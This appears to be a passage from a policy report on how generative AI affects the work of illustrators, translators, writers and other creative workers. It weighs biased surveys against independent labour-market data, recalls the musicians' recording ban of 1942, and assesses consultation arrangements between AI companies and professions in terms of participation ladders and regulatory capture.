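If illustrators who had lost work were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 30% rather than the reported 46%, and if they were five times as likely it would be 15%. The survey could also understate the share, because people who have given up illustration altogether may never see the link. If those who had lost work were only half as likely to reply, the true share would be 63%.

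For a random sample, AOI would draw 549 names from a complete list of illustrators and follow up with those who did not answer. Allowing only for chance, the result would be within about four percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. An open survey has the same chance error plus a bias of unknown size, which even 50,000 replies would not reduce. Britain has no register of illustrators, so AOI would have to build the list from membership rolls, agencies or publishers' accounts, each of which omits some illustrators.

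A membership list helps a survey measure lost work only if most members reply. About 600 of an estimated 3,000 members answered a survey by Britain's Association of Photographers, and 58% of respondents, or about 350 photographers, had lost work to generative AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). The share for the whole association would be 12% if none of the 2,400 members who did not reply had lost work, and 92% if all of them had. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't rule them out.

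The photographers' income had meanwhile risen 10% from the previous year. They may have replaced the lost jobs with others, or those who did worst may have left the association before the survey. "Lost work" can mean anything from one small commission to a whole livelihood, so the percentage of people reporting it is a poor guide to how much money a profession has lost.

The make-up of the AOI sample also affects the overall figure of 46%. Among respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalized group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. This means about 42% of the sample considered themselves part of a marginalized group. If their real share of the profession were 25%, the overall figure would fall to 42%. This correction is small, and AOI could easily make it if the real share were known.

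The rise from 32% to 46% looks like stronger evidence than either figure alone, because a bias that stays the same from year to year partly cancels out, but the survey had different respondents each year. If the question covered any time in the past, the share would also keep rising even if losses came at a steady rate, because anyone who had ever lost a job to AI would still be counted. On that reading, about a fifth of the illustrators who had not lost work to AI by 2025 (14 of 68 percentage points) lost some in the following year.

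### Earlier surveys and other samples

The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, ran an earlier survey in January 2024. It was open to the union's 12,500 members and other authors, and received almost 800 replies, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024). A third of the translators and a quarter of the illustrators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI. Translators were also the most likely to use it themselves, at 37%, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. The illustrators' share fits a rising trend, reaching 46% in 2026, but the two figures come from different organizations that collected them in different ways, and the reply rate in 2024 was no more than about 6%.

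Surveys by companies that sell AI tools have the opposite bias. Envato, which sells templates, stock images and AI tools to designers, surveyed 1,033 creative workers. *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it* (May, 2026) reported that 58% of them used AI every day. Only one in four had gained financially, though Envato had reason to hope for a higher figure. More than half did not tell their clients that they used AI. Some illustrators who think a client has replaced them with AI may therefore have lost the job to another illustrator who uses it.

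In December 2025 Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, published findings from 1,250 interviews that Claude had conducted with professionals, recruited largely through online crowd-work platforms. Among the 125 who did creative work, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved the quality of their work, but many also worried about their income and about what colleagues thought of them for using it. One voice actor reported that some kinds of work, such as industrial narration, had nearly disappeared. The interviewees were mostly people who already used AI and were willing to talk to it, so the sample leaves out those who refuse it, whereas AOI's sample probably has too many of them.

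For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations how much they would like AI to take over particular tasks in their own jobs. Workers wanted automation for 46% of tasks overall, but for only 17% in arts, design and media. No union recruited the respondents, so the creative professions' resistance is not just a product of their campaigns. These preferences are not evidence of lost work, however, since a client may use AI for a book cover whether or not the illustrator enjoys painting one.

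A survey of the whole workforce gives a far lower figure. In summer 2026 the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling company YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes, while 9% reported a promotion or advancement related to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). YouGov recruits from a panel of volunteers, so this is not a random sample either, but people don't join the panel because they have lost work to AI.

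Dixon's 3% and AOI's 46% can both be accurate. An illustrator who loses three commissions out of ten still has a job, so she could truthfully answer no in Dixon's survey and yes in AOI's. Only about 2% of American workers have jobs in arts and media, so Dixon's sample probably included fewer than thirty of them.

### What independent data show

Economists usually compare changes in a group that AI affects strongly with changes in one that it affects less, rather than asking people to explain their own losses. Lin's study of DeviantArt takes this approach. The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have changed in similar ways without AI.

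| Study | Data | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Llanos-Paredes | Translators' jobs in 695 US local labour markets after 2010 | Areas that used Google Translate less | About 28,000 fewer jobs |
| Hui, Reshef and Zhou | Freelancers on Upwork, a website for hiring them | Freelancers in less exposed occupations | Writers: 2% fewer jobs, 5.2% lower monthly earnings. Image work: 3.7% and 9.4% |
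| Demirci, Hannane and Zhu | Advertisements on a freelance website, 2021–2023 | Work that AI could not easily do | 21% fewer for writing and coding; 17% fewer for image work |
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | US payrolls, 3.5–5 million employees a month, to June 2026 | Workers of the same age in less exposed occupations | Ages 22–25: 19% below the comparison. Experienced workers: no comparable gap |
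| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey, to August 2026 | Older graduates; young people without degrees | No significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment |

Translators have the longest record because machine translation became widely available well before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared areas of the United States where people took up Google Translate quickly, after it became a phone app in 2010, with areas where they took it up slowly. Translators' employment did worse where people took it up quickly. A third factor, such as a change in immigration, could have caused both, so they repeated the analysis with an instrumental variable, meaning something that raises the use of Google Translate in some areas but should have no other effect on translators' jobs. The result held.

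According to Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), each extra percentage point of Google Translate use was associated with translator job growth about 0.7 points lower, or about 28,000 fewer jobs in all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 73,900 interpreters and translators in 2025. By a rough calculation, there might have been about 102,000 without Google Translate, which would make the occupation a little over a quarter smaller than it would have been. However, the official count includes interpreters, whom a phone app is less able to replace.

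Most of those 28,000 jobs were never created, and the people who would have held them went into other work. Because nobody had dismissed them, they had no employer to strike against and no association to join. FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that translators' pay began to fall relative to the economy-wide average at about the same time as job growth slowed, and that the number of translators has more recently fallen. Translators who had complained in 2010 that an error-ridden app would devalue their trade would have been right, even if the app was as error-ridden as they said.

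The best evidence on freelancers comes from the websites where they find work, because payroll records leave them out. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers on Upwork, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites their finding that writers had lost 2% of their jobs and 5.2% of their monthly earnings four months after ChatGPT's release. Losses were larger for image work after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another study, in which translators completed fewer tasks and earned less after ChatGPT's release, while web developers completed more and earned more.

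Demirci and colleagues found much larger falls because they counted advertisements. A writer who finds fewer advertisements for product descriptions can apply for other jobs, work for a regular client or lower her price, so her income falls by less than the number of advertisements. Clients may also have stopped advertising the smallest jobs first, in which case a 17% fall in advertisements for pictures would have reduced spending on them by less than 17%.

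These studies mostly cover low-priced work. The review found the steepest falls in high-volume or lower-quality work, and weaker evidence that highly rated freelancers lost out too. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes a similar split in translation, where AI threatens lower-value work while technology-related jobs for linguists look healthy. A profession's spokespeople tend to be established members, such as prize-winning literary translators or the actor who regularly dubs a film star into German. If the losses fall first on beginners and on people who write instruction manuals, a protest by established members could understate the harm to the occupation and overstate the danger to the protesters.

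Some illustrators have changed what they draw. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators* found that on Pixiv, artists who drew characters from series such as Pokémon cut their uploads most where there were the most AI pictures of those characters. Artists who faced more of this competition also spread their work over more series and avoided the tags that AI pictures used. A fall in uploads for one popular series would therefore overstate how much less its artists were drawing.

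### Payrolls and the young

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a payroll processor for American employers, and divided occupations into fifths by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace with the others, a gap that had been 15% a year earlier. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

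Over the same period, employment across all ages rose by about 4% in the most exposed fifth and by 6% overall, so there was no general displacement. The three economists call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they caution that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI spread, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records.

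Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one of those national surveys and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both results can be true, because a graduate who doesn't get a job at an advertising agency may take one in a shop. She would then be missing from the first study's exposed occupations but would not be unemployed in the second.

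For the professions that have protested, the main weakness of the payroll data is that they include only full-time employees and few firms with fewer than ten staff. If an illustrator sold covers to eight publishers and all eight stopped buying, the loss would not appear in the data. Other broad data have the same weakness. Christos Makridis, a researcher at the polling company Gallup, found no collapse in artistic work. *The Future of Creative Work*, by the software company Adobe, counted 8% more advertisements for creative jobs in the United States in April 2026 than in the previous September. These results make a general collapse of creative employment unlikely, but they do not rule out a large loss of freelance commissions.

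Screenwriters and voice actors are harder to study because they move from one short contract to another. The Writers Guild of America counted 1,319 fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the one before, a fall of 42%. That season included most of the writers' strike and came as streaming services were cutting back on new series, so AI is unlikely to explain most of the fall. A researcher could study voice actors by collecting pay rates and job counts from casting websites before and after good AI voices became available, and comparing narration with work that still needs a person present, such as live events.

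### A comparison for writers

In a late 2025 University of Cambridge study, 51% of British novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 85% expected it to reduce their future income, and 39% said it had already reduced their income (*Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*). The closest independent figure is the 5.2% fall in writers' monthly earnings on Upwork.

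| | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 51% | Novelists who expect AI to replace their work entirely |
| Forecast | 85% | Novelists who expect a lower income because of AI |
| Members' report | 39% | Novelists whose income AI has already reduced |
| Independent data | 5.2% | Fall in freelance writers' average earnings, four months after ChatGPT |

The report and the independent figure are compatible, though they look very different. If 39% of writers had lost income and the rest had lost nothing, an average fall of 5.2% would mean an average loss of about 13% for those affected. That is serious for someone on a low income, but far less than they would lose if they had been replaced.

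Cambridge's example of novelists' losses was the other writing that supports them, such as copywriting, which is the sort of work people buy on Upwork. The two sources therefore partly describe the same loss. The Upwork figure dates from early 2023, and the models have improved greatly since, so it is better read as a minimum than as an estimate of the damage today. The novelists' forecast of complete replacement cannot be tested yet. They knew what their own clients had stopped buying, but they could not predict the models of 2030 any better than anyone else.

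A lab could treat the 39% as a reason to look for lost income and the 5.2% as evidence that some of the loss is real. The 51% mostly measures fear. That fear may do harm if it stops people from becoming novelists, but the figure adds little to an estimate of how many books AI will write.

### Gains that a protest leaves out

A profession has no reason to count the people who benefit from cheaper work, and few of those who benefit have reason to organize. When eBay began translating its listings automatically in 2014, American sellers' exports through the site to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 10.9%, according to a 2019 study by Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu. Many of those sellers were small and would never have paid a translator for each listing. The 2023 OECD paper *Not lost in translation* also predicted that machine translation would help people who speak different languages deal with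 one another, though it warned about poor accuracy.

The size of the gain depends on whether the work would have existed anyway. In an invented example, a small press earns £3 a copy on an 80,000-word novel and can pay £7,200 for a human translation or £3,600 for a post-edited machine translation. It needs to sell 2,400 copies to cover the translator's fee, but only 1,200 to cover the post-editor's. If it expects to sell 1,800, machine translation leads to an English edition and £3,600 of work that would not otherwise have existed. If it expects to sell 5,000, it would have hired the translator anyway. The translator then loses £7,200 or takes the post-editing for half the money, and readers get a perhaps worse version of a book they would have had regardless.

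A survey of translators records work lost to AI but misses titles that would not have been translated without it. Comparing the number of titles translated each year with translators' earnings would help to separate the two. Amazon said it used AI dubbing for titles that would not otherwise have been dubbed, but then put AI dubs on series that already had human ones, which suggests that outsiders should check such claims title by title.

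Writers can gain as well. In the Bookseller column *AI is giving writers the support publishing cannot*, Marian Stan argues that AI can give aspiring novelists the editorial advice they have long struggled to get. This is an opinion, and editors could object that the advice is bad. But the people it helps are unpublished, so they seldom belong to a writers' union. Dixon's respondents who had won promotions also gained and had no one to speak for them.

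More works for sale do not always benefit the public. Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Fortune, 2026) describes a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon in which AI had written at least half the text. Readers gain from cheap books only if they can find the ones worth reading, and human authors lose sales when readers cannot. A fair account would weigh the savings against the time buyers waste on bad books.

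### The musicians' recording ban of 1942

An earlier forecast of lost work came from the American Federation of Musicians, led by James Petrillo, which stopped its members from making records for the commercial labels on 1 August 1942. Petrillo argued that jukeboxes and radio stations were using musicians' own recordings to put them out of work. A bar that had hired a trio could now buy a jukebox that played the trio's records. His members had already seen sound films replace cinema orchestras around 1930, which eliminated about 22,000 jobs by the union's own account.

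Decca settled in September 1943, and the other two major labels, RCA Victor and Columbia, held out until November 1944. The labels agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which paid musicians to play free concerts for the public. Petrillo had not seriously expected to end recorded music.

He was largely right about steady work for ordinary players. Over the following two decades, most American radio stations gave up their staff orchestras, and bars and dance halls that had once hired bands played records instead. But recorded music was only one cause. Television drew people away from dance halls, a federal tax introduced during the war made venues with dancing more expensive, and touring with sixteen musicians cost too much. Because records and radio had reached almost the whole country by 1942, there is no unaffected area to use as a comparison, and nobody can divide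 the loss among these causes as Llanos-Paredes and Frey did for translators.

The forecast also missed who would gain. Listeners far from any city could hear the best orchestras in the country for the price of a record. A few performers became far richer than any bandleader of the 1930s. Singers did well even during the ban, because most did not belong to the union and the labels kept recording them with choirs instead of bands. Some historians think this helped singers replace bandleaders as the stars of popular music, in which case the musicians' protest sped up part of the change they feared.

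In 1947 Congress barred employers from paying into funds that a union alone controlled, and in 1948 Petrillo called a second recording ban. The ban ended with a new fund under an independent trustee, which still pays for free concerts. Musicians could be hired for these concerts without proving that a particular jukebox had taken their job. A trade whose members cannot tell why a client stopped calling would have the same reason to prefer such a fund to individual claims.

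## Trials of consultation between AI companies and professions

The musicians won their fund only after two recording bans. Before anyone stops work, a company can ask people in a profession what they expect, and several AI companies now have formal channels for doing so.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed account of how AI companies consulted outsiders before these disputes. It was published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies, and draws on 12 interviews held between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine interviewees worked for AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts. Most interviewees could name methods of public participation but gave few examples from their own work. The method they mentioned most was asking outside specialists for feedback on a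 product, and participants got no power to make decisions.

The interviewees described five obstacles. Consultation takes a lot of time and money, much of it before the company needs an answer. Nobody is specifically responsible for it, so teams seldom learn from one another's attempts. Many interviewees worried about exploiting people, and one recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Companies have little reason to publish what they learn and may regard it as a trade secret. A general-purpose model has so many uses that it is hard to know whom to ask.

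A protest makes that last problem easier to solve, because illustrators who object to an image generator have already identified the product, the use and some of the people it affects. The other four obstacles remain. The researchers mostly interviewed people already interested in participation, so AI companies as a whole probably consulted even less than the interviews suggest.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) later found much the same from a review of published projects and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. Most projects asked people about narrow matters, such as a system's interface, and left the main design decisions to the developers.

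Anthropic went further in an experiment, training a chatbot on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in 2023. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) found that this model showed less bias than one trained on the company's own rules and did about as well on language and maths. Anthropic's researchers still decided how to turn the public's statements into rules. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had adopted one principle from the exercise, on disability rights.

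### Co-optation and the ladder of participation

Companies may also consult people mainly to stop them objecting. The sociologist Philip Selznick described how this works in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government created in 1933 to build dams and supply electricity and fertilizer. The TVA's leaders faced powerful opponents and protected the agency partly by bringing outsiders into its decision-making, which Selznick called co-optation.

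In his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), Philip Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organization gives outsiders a public role, such as a place on a local committee, but keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it quietly gives real power to a group that could harm it. The TVA let the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, run its farm programme. These allies defended the TVA politically, but they favoured better-off farmers, and the TVA ended up siding with them against a federal agency that helped poor tenants.

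A lab that set up an advisory board of illustrators and ignored its advice would be practising formal co-optation, the kind critics of AI partnerships usually mean. Informal co-optation, such as privately letting one talent agency veto a lab's features, can lead to capture.

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks participation on eight rungs by how much power people are given. Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban renewal, called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

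| Rung | What it would mean at an AI company | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | The profession runs the programme | None |
| 7. Delegated power | The profession has the last word on some decisions | The teachers' academy, on its curriculum |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate terms that neither can change alone | The teachers' privacy standard |
| 5. Placation | Advisers have seats, but the company can overrule them | None |
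| 4. Consultation | The company asks for views and then decides | Workers' feedback to Microsoft; OpenAI's clinicians; the EU complaint contact |
| 3. Informing | The company explains its plans | Microsoft's briefings for labour leaders |
| 2. Therapy | The company tries to cure objectors of their views | None |
| 1. Manipulation | The company uses people's names for show | None proven |

### Microsoft and the AFL-CIO

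In December 2023, a month after Hollywood's actors ended their strike, Microsoft announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. They aimed to share information about AI with labour leaders and workers, bring workers' expertise into its development, and shape public policy on skills. Workers would give feedback directly to the people who build Microsoft's AI, according to *Microsoft and AFL-CIO Partner on Developing AI*, published by SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

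None of the three goals gives workers a vote on a product or requires Microsoft to report what it did with their feedback, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed anything. That puts the feedback channel on the consultation rung. The joint policy work is closer to partnership, but it concerns legislation, not Microsoft's own deployment decisions. The goals also don't include any payment to the federation.

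The firmest term of Microsoft's new framework with the AFL-CIO concerned union organizing. Microsoft had already agreed to stay neutral when video game workers considered joining the Communications Workers of America, and the framework extended that commitment to the AFL-CIO's other unions. Neutrality can give workers more power than consultation does. That same month, game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, reached an agreement requiring the company to notify their union when AI might affect their work and to bargain over the effects if the union asks.

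But those testers are Microsoft's employees, and neutrality of this kind does nothing for freelancers.

Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, argued that the partnership recognized workers' "critical role" in developing and regulating AI, as quoted by the Minneapolis Regional Labor Federation. ITPro's headline was more sceptical: *Microsoft seeks to ward off potential union action over AI job risks*. GeekWire described the deal as part of a public campaign to set Microsoft apart from its rivals. Even if Microsoft had both motives, its neutrality promise is useful to workers who want to organize, but the value of the feedback channel depends on what the company does with the feedback.

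### The teachers' academy and its privacy standard

The American Federation of Teachers, an AFL-CIO union with 1.8 million members, accepted both money from AI companies and access to them. In July 2025 it launched the National Academy for AI Instruction with its New York affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers. The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten in the United States, to use AI.

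The American Federation of Teachers' National Academy for AI Instruction has a budget of $23 million over five years, or about $58 per teacher it plans to train. Microsoft is providing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI said $2 million of its share is in-kind support, such as engineering help and computing. Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reported that the companies also expected to learn how to adapt their products to classrooms.

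The union kept control of the teaching. Its president, Randi Weingarten, told Education Week (2026) that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. The academy has delegated power only over the curriculum, and only while it has funding. The companies were slower to accept its standards for safety and privacy because, Weingarten said, they would have to change their products.

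Microsoft signed the standard on 9 September 2026, 14 months after the academy's launch. At the time, the AFT was still negotiating with OpenAI, the academy's second-largest funder. In November the union announced a binding agreement with Anthropic (AFT, 2026).

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets out ten principles. A company that signs may not train models on students' or teachers' data, except to improve safety and security systems. It may not offer companion features that foster emotional attachment, and features that let AI act for a student outside the company's own systems must stay off unless a school administrator turns them on. The company must report data breaches within 72 hours and pay for a study of how well its school products work for different groups of students. It has no say in choosing the researchers.

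These commitments are substantial but limited. The standard lasts two years unless both sides renew it. It covers only AI products designed and marketed mainly for education, and school districts get its protections only if they ask for them.

Suppose a teacher in Ohio uploads her class's essays to an AI marking tool, and the company trains a model on them. If the district's contract includes the standard, the district can seek damages, and can end the contract if the company doesn't fix the breach. Otherwise, the standard doesn't protect the district. If the teacher pasted the essays into an ordinary office AI assistant instead, the standard probably doesn't apply, although privacy law still might.

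Like SAG-AFTRA's agreement with Replica Studios, the standard binds an AI company directly. The academy can also enforce it, and can go to court immediately to stop prohibited training. For other violations, it must first consult the company's senior staff and give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. If that fails, it can remove the company from the standard and announce the removal. But Microsoft provides more than half of the academy's budget, so the academy would be acting against its largest funder.

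Arnstein thought partnerships worked best when the citizens' group had its own organized base and could pay its own lawyers and experts. The AFT has that through its members' dues, but the academy does not. The standard still belongs on the partnership rung because the union negotiated terms that Microsoft cannot change alone. However, a body that the companies did not fund would be a more credible enforcer.

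### The argument over the teachers' deal

Union leaders say that AI has already reached schools and that nobody else is protecting teachers or pupils. The AFT told supporters in an email that "no one is going to help us but us" and that educators had helped design the curriculum and test the tools. Weingarten called anything short of enforceable terms "simply a wish list".

Josh Golin, who heads the children's advocacy group Fairplay, said the Microsoft deal "places an unfair burden on schools" and that Congress and the states should have set rules for the whole industry, Common Dreams reported. The union also wants legislation, so they disagree mainly about whether a contract is worth having in the meantime. Districts with few lawyers are the least likely to ask for the standard, which supports Golin's point.

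The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication hostile to union leaderships in general, is harsher. It says that union members neither voted on the Microsoft agreement nor gave their views on it, and that the union has agreed to police teachers on the company's behalf. The email's claim about educators' involvement concerns the training, so it does not answer the first complaint. The second is partly right, because the academy must teach that educators may not use AI to grade without human review, a rule that binds teachers. But another clause binds Microsoft, whose systems may not make decisions for teachers or students without allowing for human review.

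Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, raised a more technical problem. Companies may still use records of how people use their tools to improve products if they first remove identifying information, but studies of other kinds of data have found that AI can often work out who such records describe.

The union's leaders have not stopped opposing the companies' products, which suggests that the companies did not buy the union's silence. In a speech in May 2026, Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, supports New York City's one-year ban on student use of AI in most of its schools, even though the academy is based in his union's headquarters. The companies may still have benefited, because the academy teaches people to use AI and the union's endorsement may reassure districts that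 would otherwise have bought nothing. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare AI purchases in districts that took part with purchases in similar districts that did not.

### OpenAI's clinicians

Psychologists have also raised concerns about harms to people outside their profession. In early 2025, the American Psychological Association warned the US Federal Trade Commission about chatbots that pose as therapists. Psychologists had an interest in the outcome because they compete with such chatbots for clients, but anyone could check the complaint by reading the chatbots' conversations.

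OpenAI built its own network of clinicians instead of negotiating with a professional body. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported in early September that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise on mental health and help evaluate models. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company. The lawsuit may have influenced OpenAI more than any profession's warning. A court in California has since combined several similar cases into one proceeding.

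By late October OpenAI's network of clinicians had nearly 300 members in 60 countries, and more than 170 of them had worked on the project, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated different models' replies and gave general advice. OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad replies, had outside experts review them, and used them to train the model. The announcement does not give the clinicians' fees.

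About 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, OpenAI estimated. With the 800 million weekly users it reported that month, that would be about 1.2 million people. The announcement gave three measures of improvement:

| Kind of conversation | Undesired replies, as clinicians rated them against GPT-4o, an older model | Undesired replies in real use, by OpenAI's estimate | Acceptable replies in OpenAI's automated test, before and after |
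|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 39% fewer | 65% fewer | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer | 65% fewer | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 42% fewer | 80% fewer | 50% → 97% |

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's own two measures showed. The figures are not directly comparable, because only the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. The clinicians' figures are the better evidence, though, because OpenAI defined what counted as acceptable in its own measures. Clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, while two people choosing at random between two verdicts would agree half the time.

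OpenAI chose the clinicians, set their tasks and decided what to release, so this is consultation. Yet it produced a larger measured change than the arrangements higher on the ladder. OpenAI also gave figures that others can at least dispute, whereas the joint statement it had signed with SAG-AFTRA a week earlier gave none. The ladder ranks arrangements by who decides, so a low rung does not mean that the advice was bad or ignored. But the clinicians could not have insisted on safer replies if OpenAI had decided that those replies made ChatGPT less popular.

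The network's experts also cannot speak for everyone affected. Someone who has confided in ChatGPT during a crisis may disagree with a psychiatrist about which reply would have helped, and therapists who refused to join the network may have stronger objections than those who accepted. A lab that recruits its own advisers can claim the support of 170 experts without consulting any professional association.

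### The complaint contact in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter must name a contact to whom rights holders or organizations acting for them can send complaints electronically.

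A complaint must be precise and supported by evidence. The company must handle it diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time, unless it is plainly unfounded or the company has already answered an identical one from the same person. This duty goes a little beyond Arnstein's idea of consultation, in which citizens have no assurance that anyone will take account of their views. But rights holders can complain only about breaches of the code, and have no say in what the company trains on next. The company judges the complaint itself, although the rights holder can still go to court.

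It is hard for an illustrator to prove that an AI company used her work. Her website's records might show that a crawler ignored her block, but not that another crawler copied her picture from a fan's page. *European Artists' Organisations in joint appeal*, published by the Danish music rights society Koda, reports that about forty organizations of artists and creative industries raised this objection. Companies don't have to disclose their training data in detail, so the organizations think it is "virtually impossible" for rights holders to tell whether a company used their work.

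Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organizations, thought the final code was notably better for rights holders than earlier drafts. Both views are reasonable, since a complaints contact is better than none but is of little use to people who cannot see what happened. The code also requires companies to publish information about their crawlers, which would help. The signatories were still discussing that duty with the EU's AI Office on 17 July 2026, a year after the code was published, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

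It is difficult to tell how well the contacts work, because the code does not require companies to publish how many complaints they receive or what they do about them. Publishing the number of complaints each company receives and upholds would let artists judge whether complaining is worth the effort.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025).

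Illustrators and performers have been in dispute with Stability AI, OpenAI, ByteDance and Meta in particular. Of these, only OpenAI has signed the AI Act's code of practice. The Act still requires Meta to have a copyright policy, but an illustrator whose Instagram pictures it has trained on cannot hold it to the code's rules on complaints.

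## Safeguards against capture and a procedure for labs

Clinicians, teachers and illustrators know things about AI products that labs don't, and they stand to gain or lose from labs' decisions. A lab that listens to them risks capture, in which a decision meant to serve everyone affected comes to serve one organized group. Government regulators have faced the same risk for more than a century, and researchers have studied them far more closely than they have studied AI labs.

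### What counts as capture

George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that industries usually get regulation for their own benefit. American quotas on imported oil cost the public at least $5 billion a year, but each driver lost too little to make it worth learning about the quotas and fighting them. Stigler predicted that any occupation with enough political power would try to control who may enter it, and that industries would try to suppress substitutes. For example, butter producers wanted to hold back margarine, and building unions used building codes to block labour-saving materials.

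AI pictures compete with illustrators' work, so on Stigler's theory illustrators would seek limits on them whether or not the pictures harmed the public. He would not have expected illustrators to win much from governments. He compared ten licensed professions with seven unlicensed ones, which included artists and musicians. Members of the licensed professions earned more on average ($8,741 against $5,768 a year) and worked less often for employers with a reason to oppose licensing. A lab is easier to influence than a legislature because it can block an output quickly and without a vote.

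Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Others have since used it freely, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that they seldom prove capture occurred. Every decision benefits somebody, so showing that a group benefited doesn't prove capture. In 1927, for example, American regulators refused to widen the broadcast radio band, and scholars later called this a favour to existing stations. A chapter in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence, and listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

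Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. They accept that a union could do the same. Suppose a lab postpones a dubbing tool for a year after voice actors object, and blind viewers, who can't read subtitles, go without. To prove capture, a critic would have to do three things:

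1. Explain what would have served everyone affected, in terms that others can dispute. Here it might be a prompt release with a ban on copying named actors.
2. Show that the decision moved away from this and towards what the actors wanted. The lab's earlier launch plan would help.
3. Show that the actors deliberately brought the change about. If the lab's engineers needed the year to fix a fault, the actors were merely lucky.

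By this standard, Amazon's withdrawal of its AI anime dubs was probably not capture. Voice actors benefited, but so did the fans who had complained about the acting.

Capture can also happen gradually. A lab might consult only groups able to sue, such as film studios and talent agencies, and never hear objections from freelance subtitlers or viewers. Its staff could then come to see fairness as the agencies do. Carpenter and Moss call the softening of rules at a group's urging "corrosive capture". An agency could accept a loose consent rule for everyone in return for licence fees for its own clients, and performers without agents would lose their protection.

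The two editors think most capture is weak, meaning it reduces the benefits of regulation without cancelling them. By analogy, a lab has reason to try repairing a consultation that favours one group before giving up on consultation altogether.

### The AIDS activists

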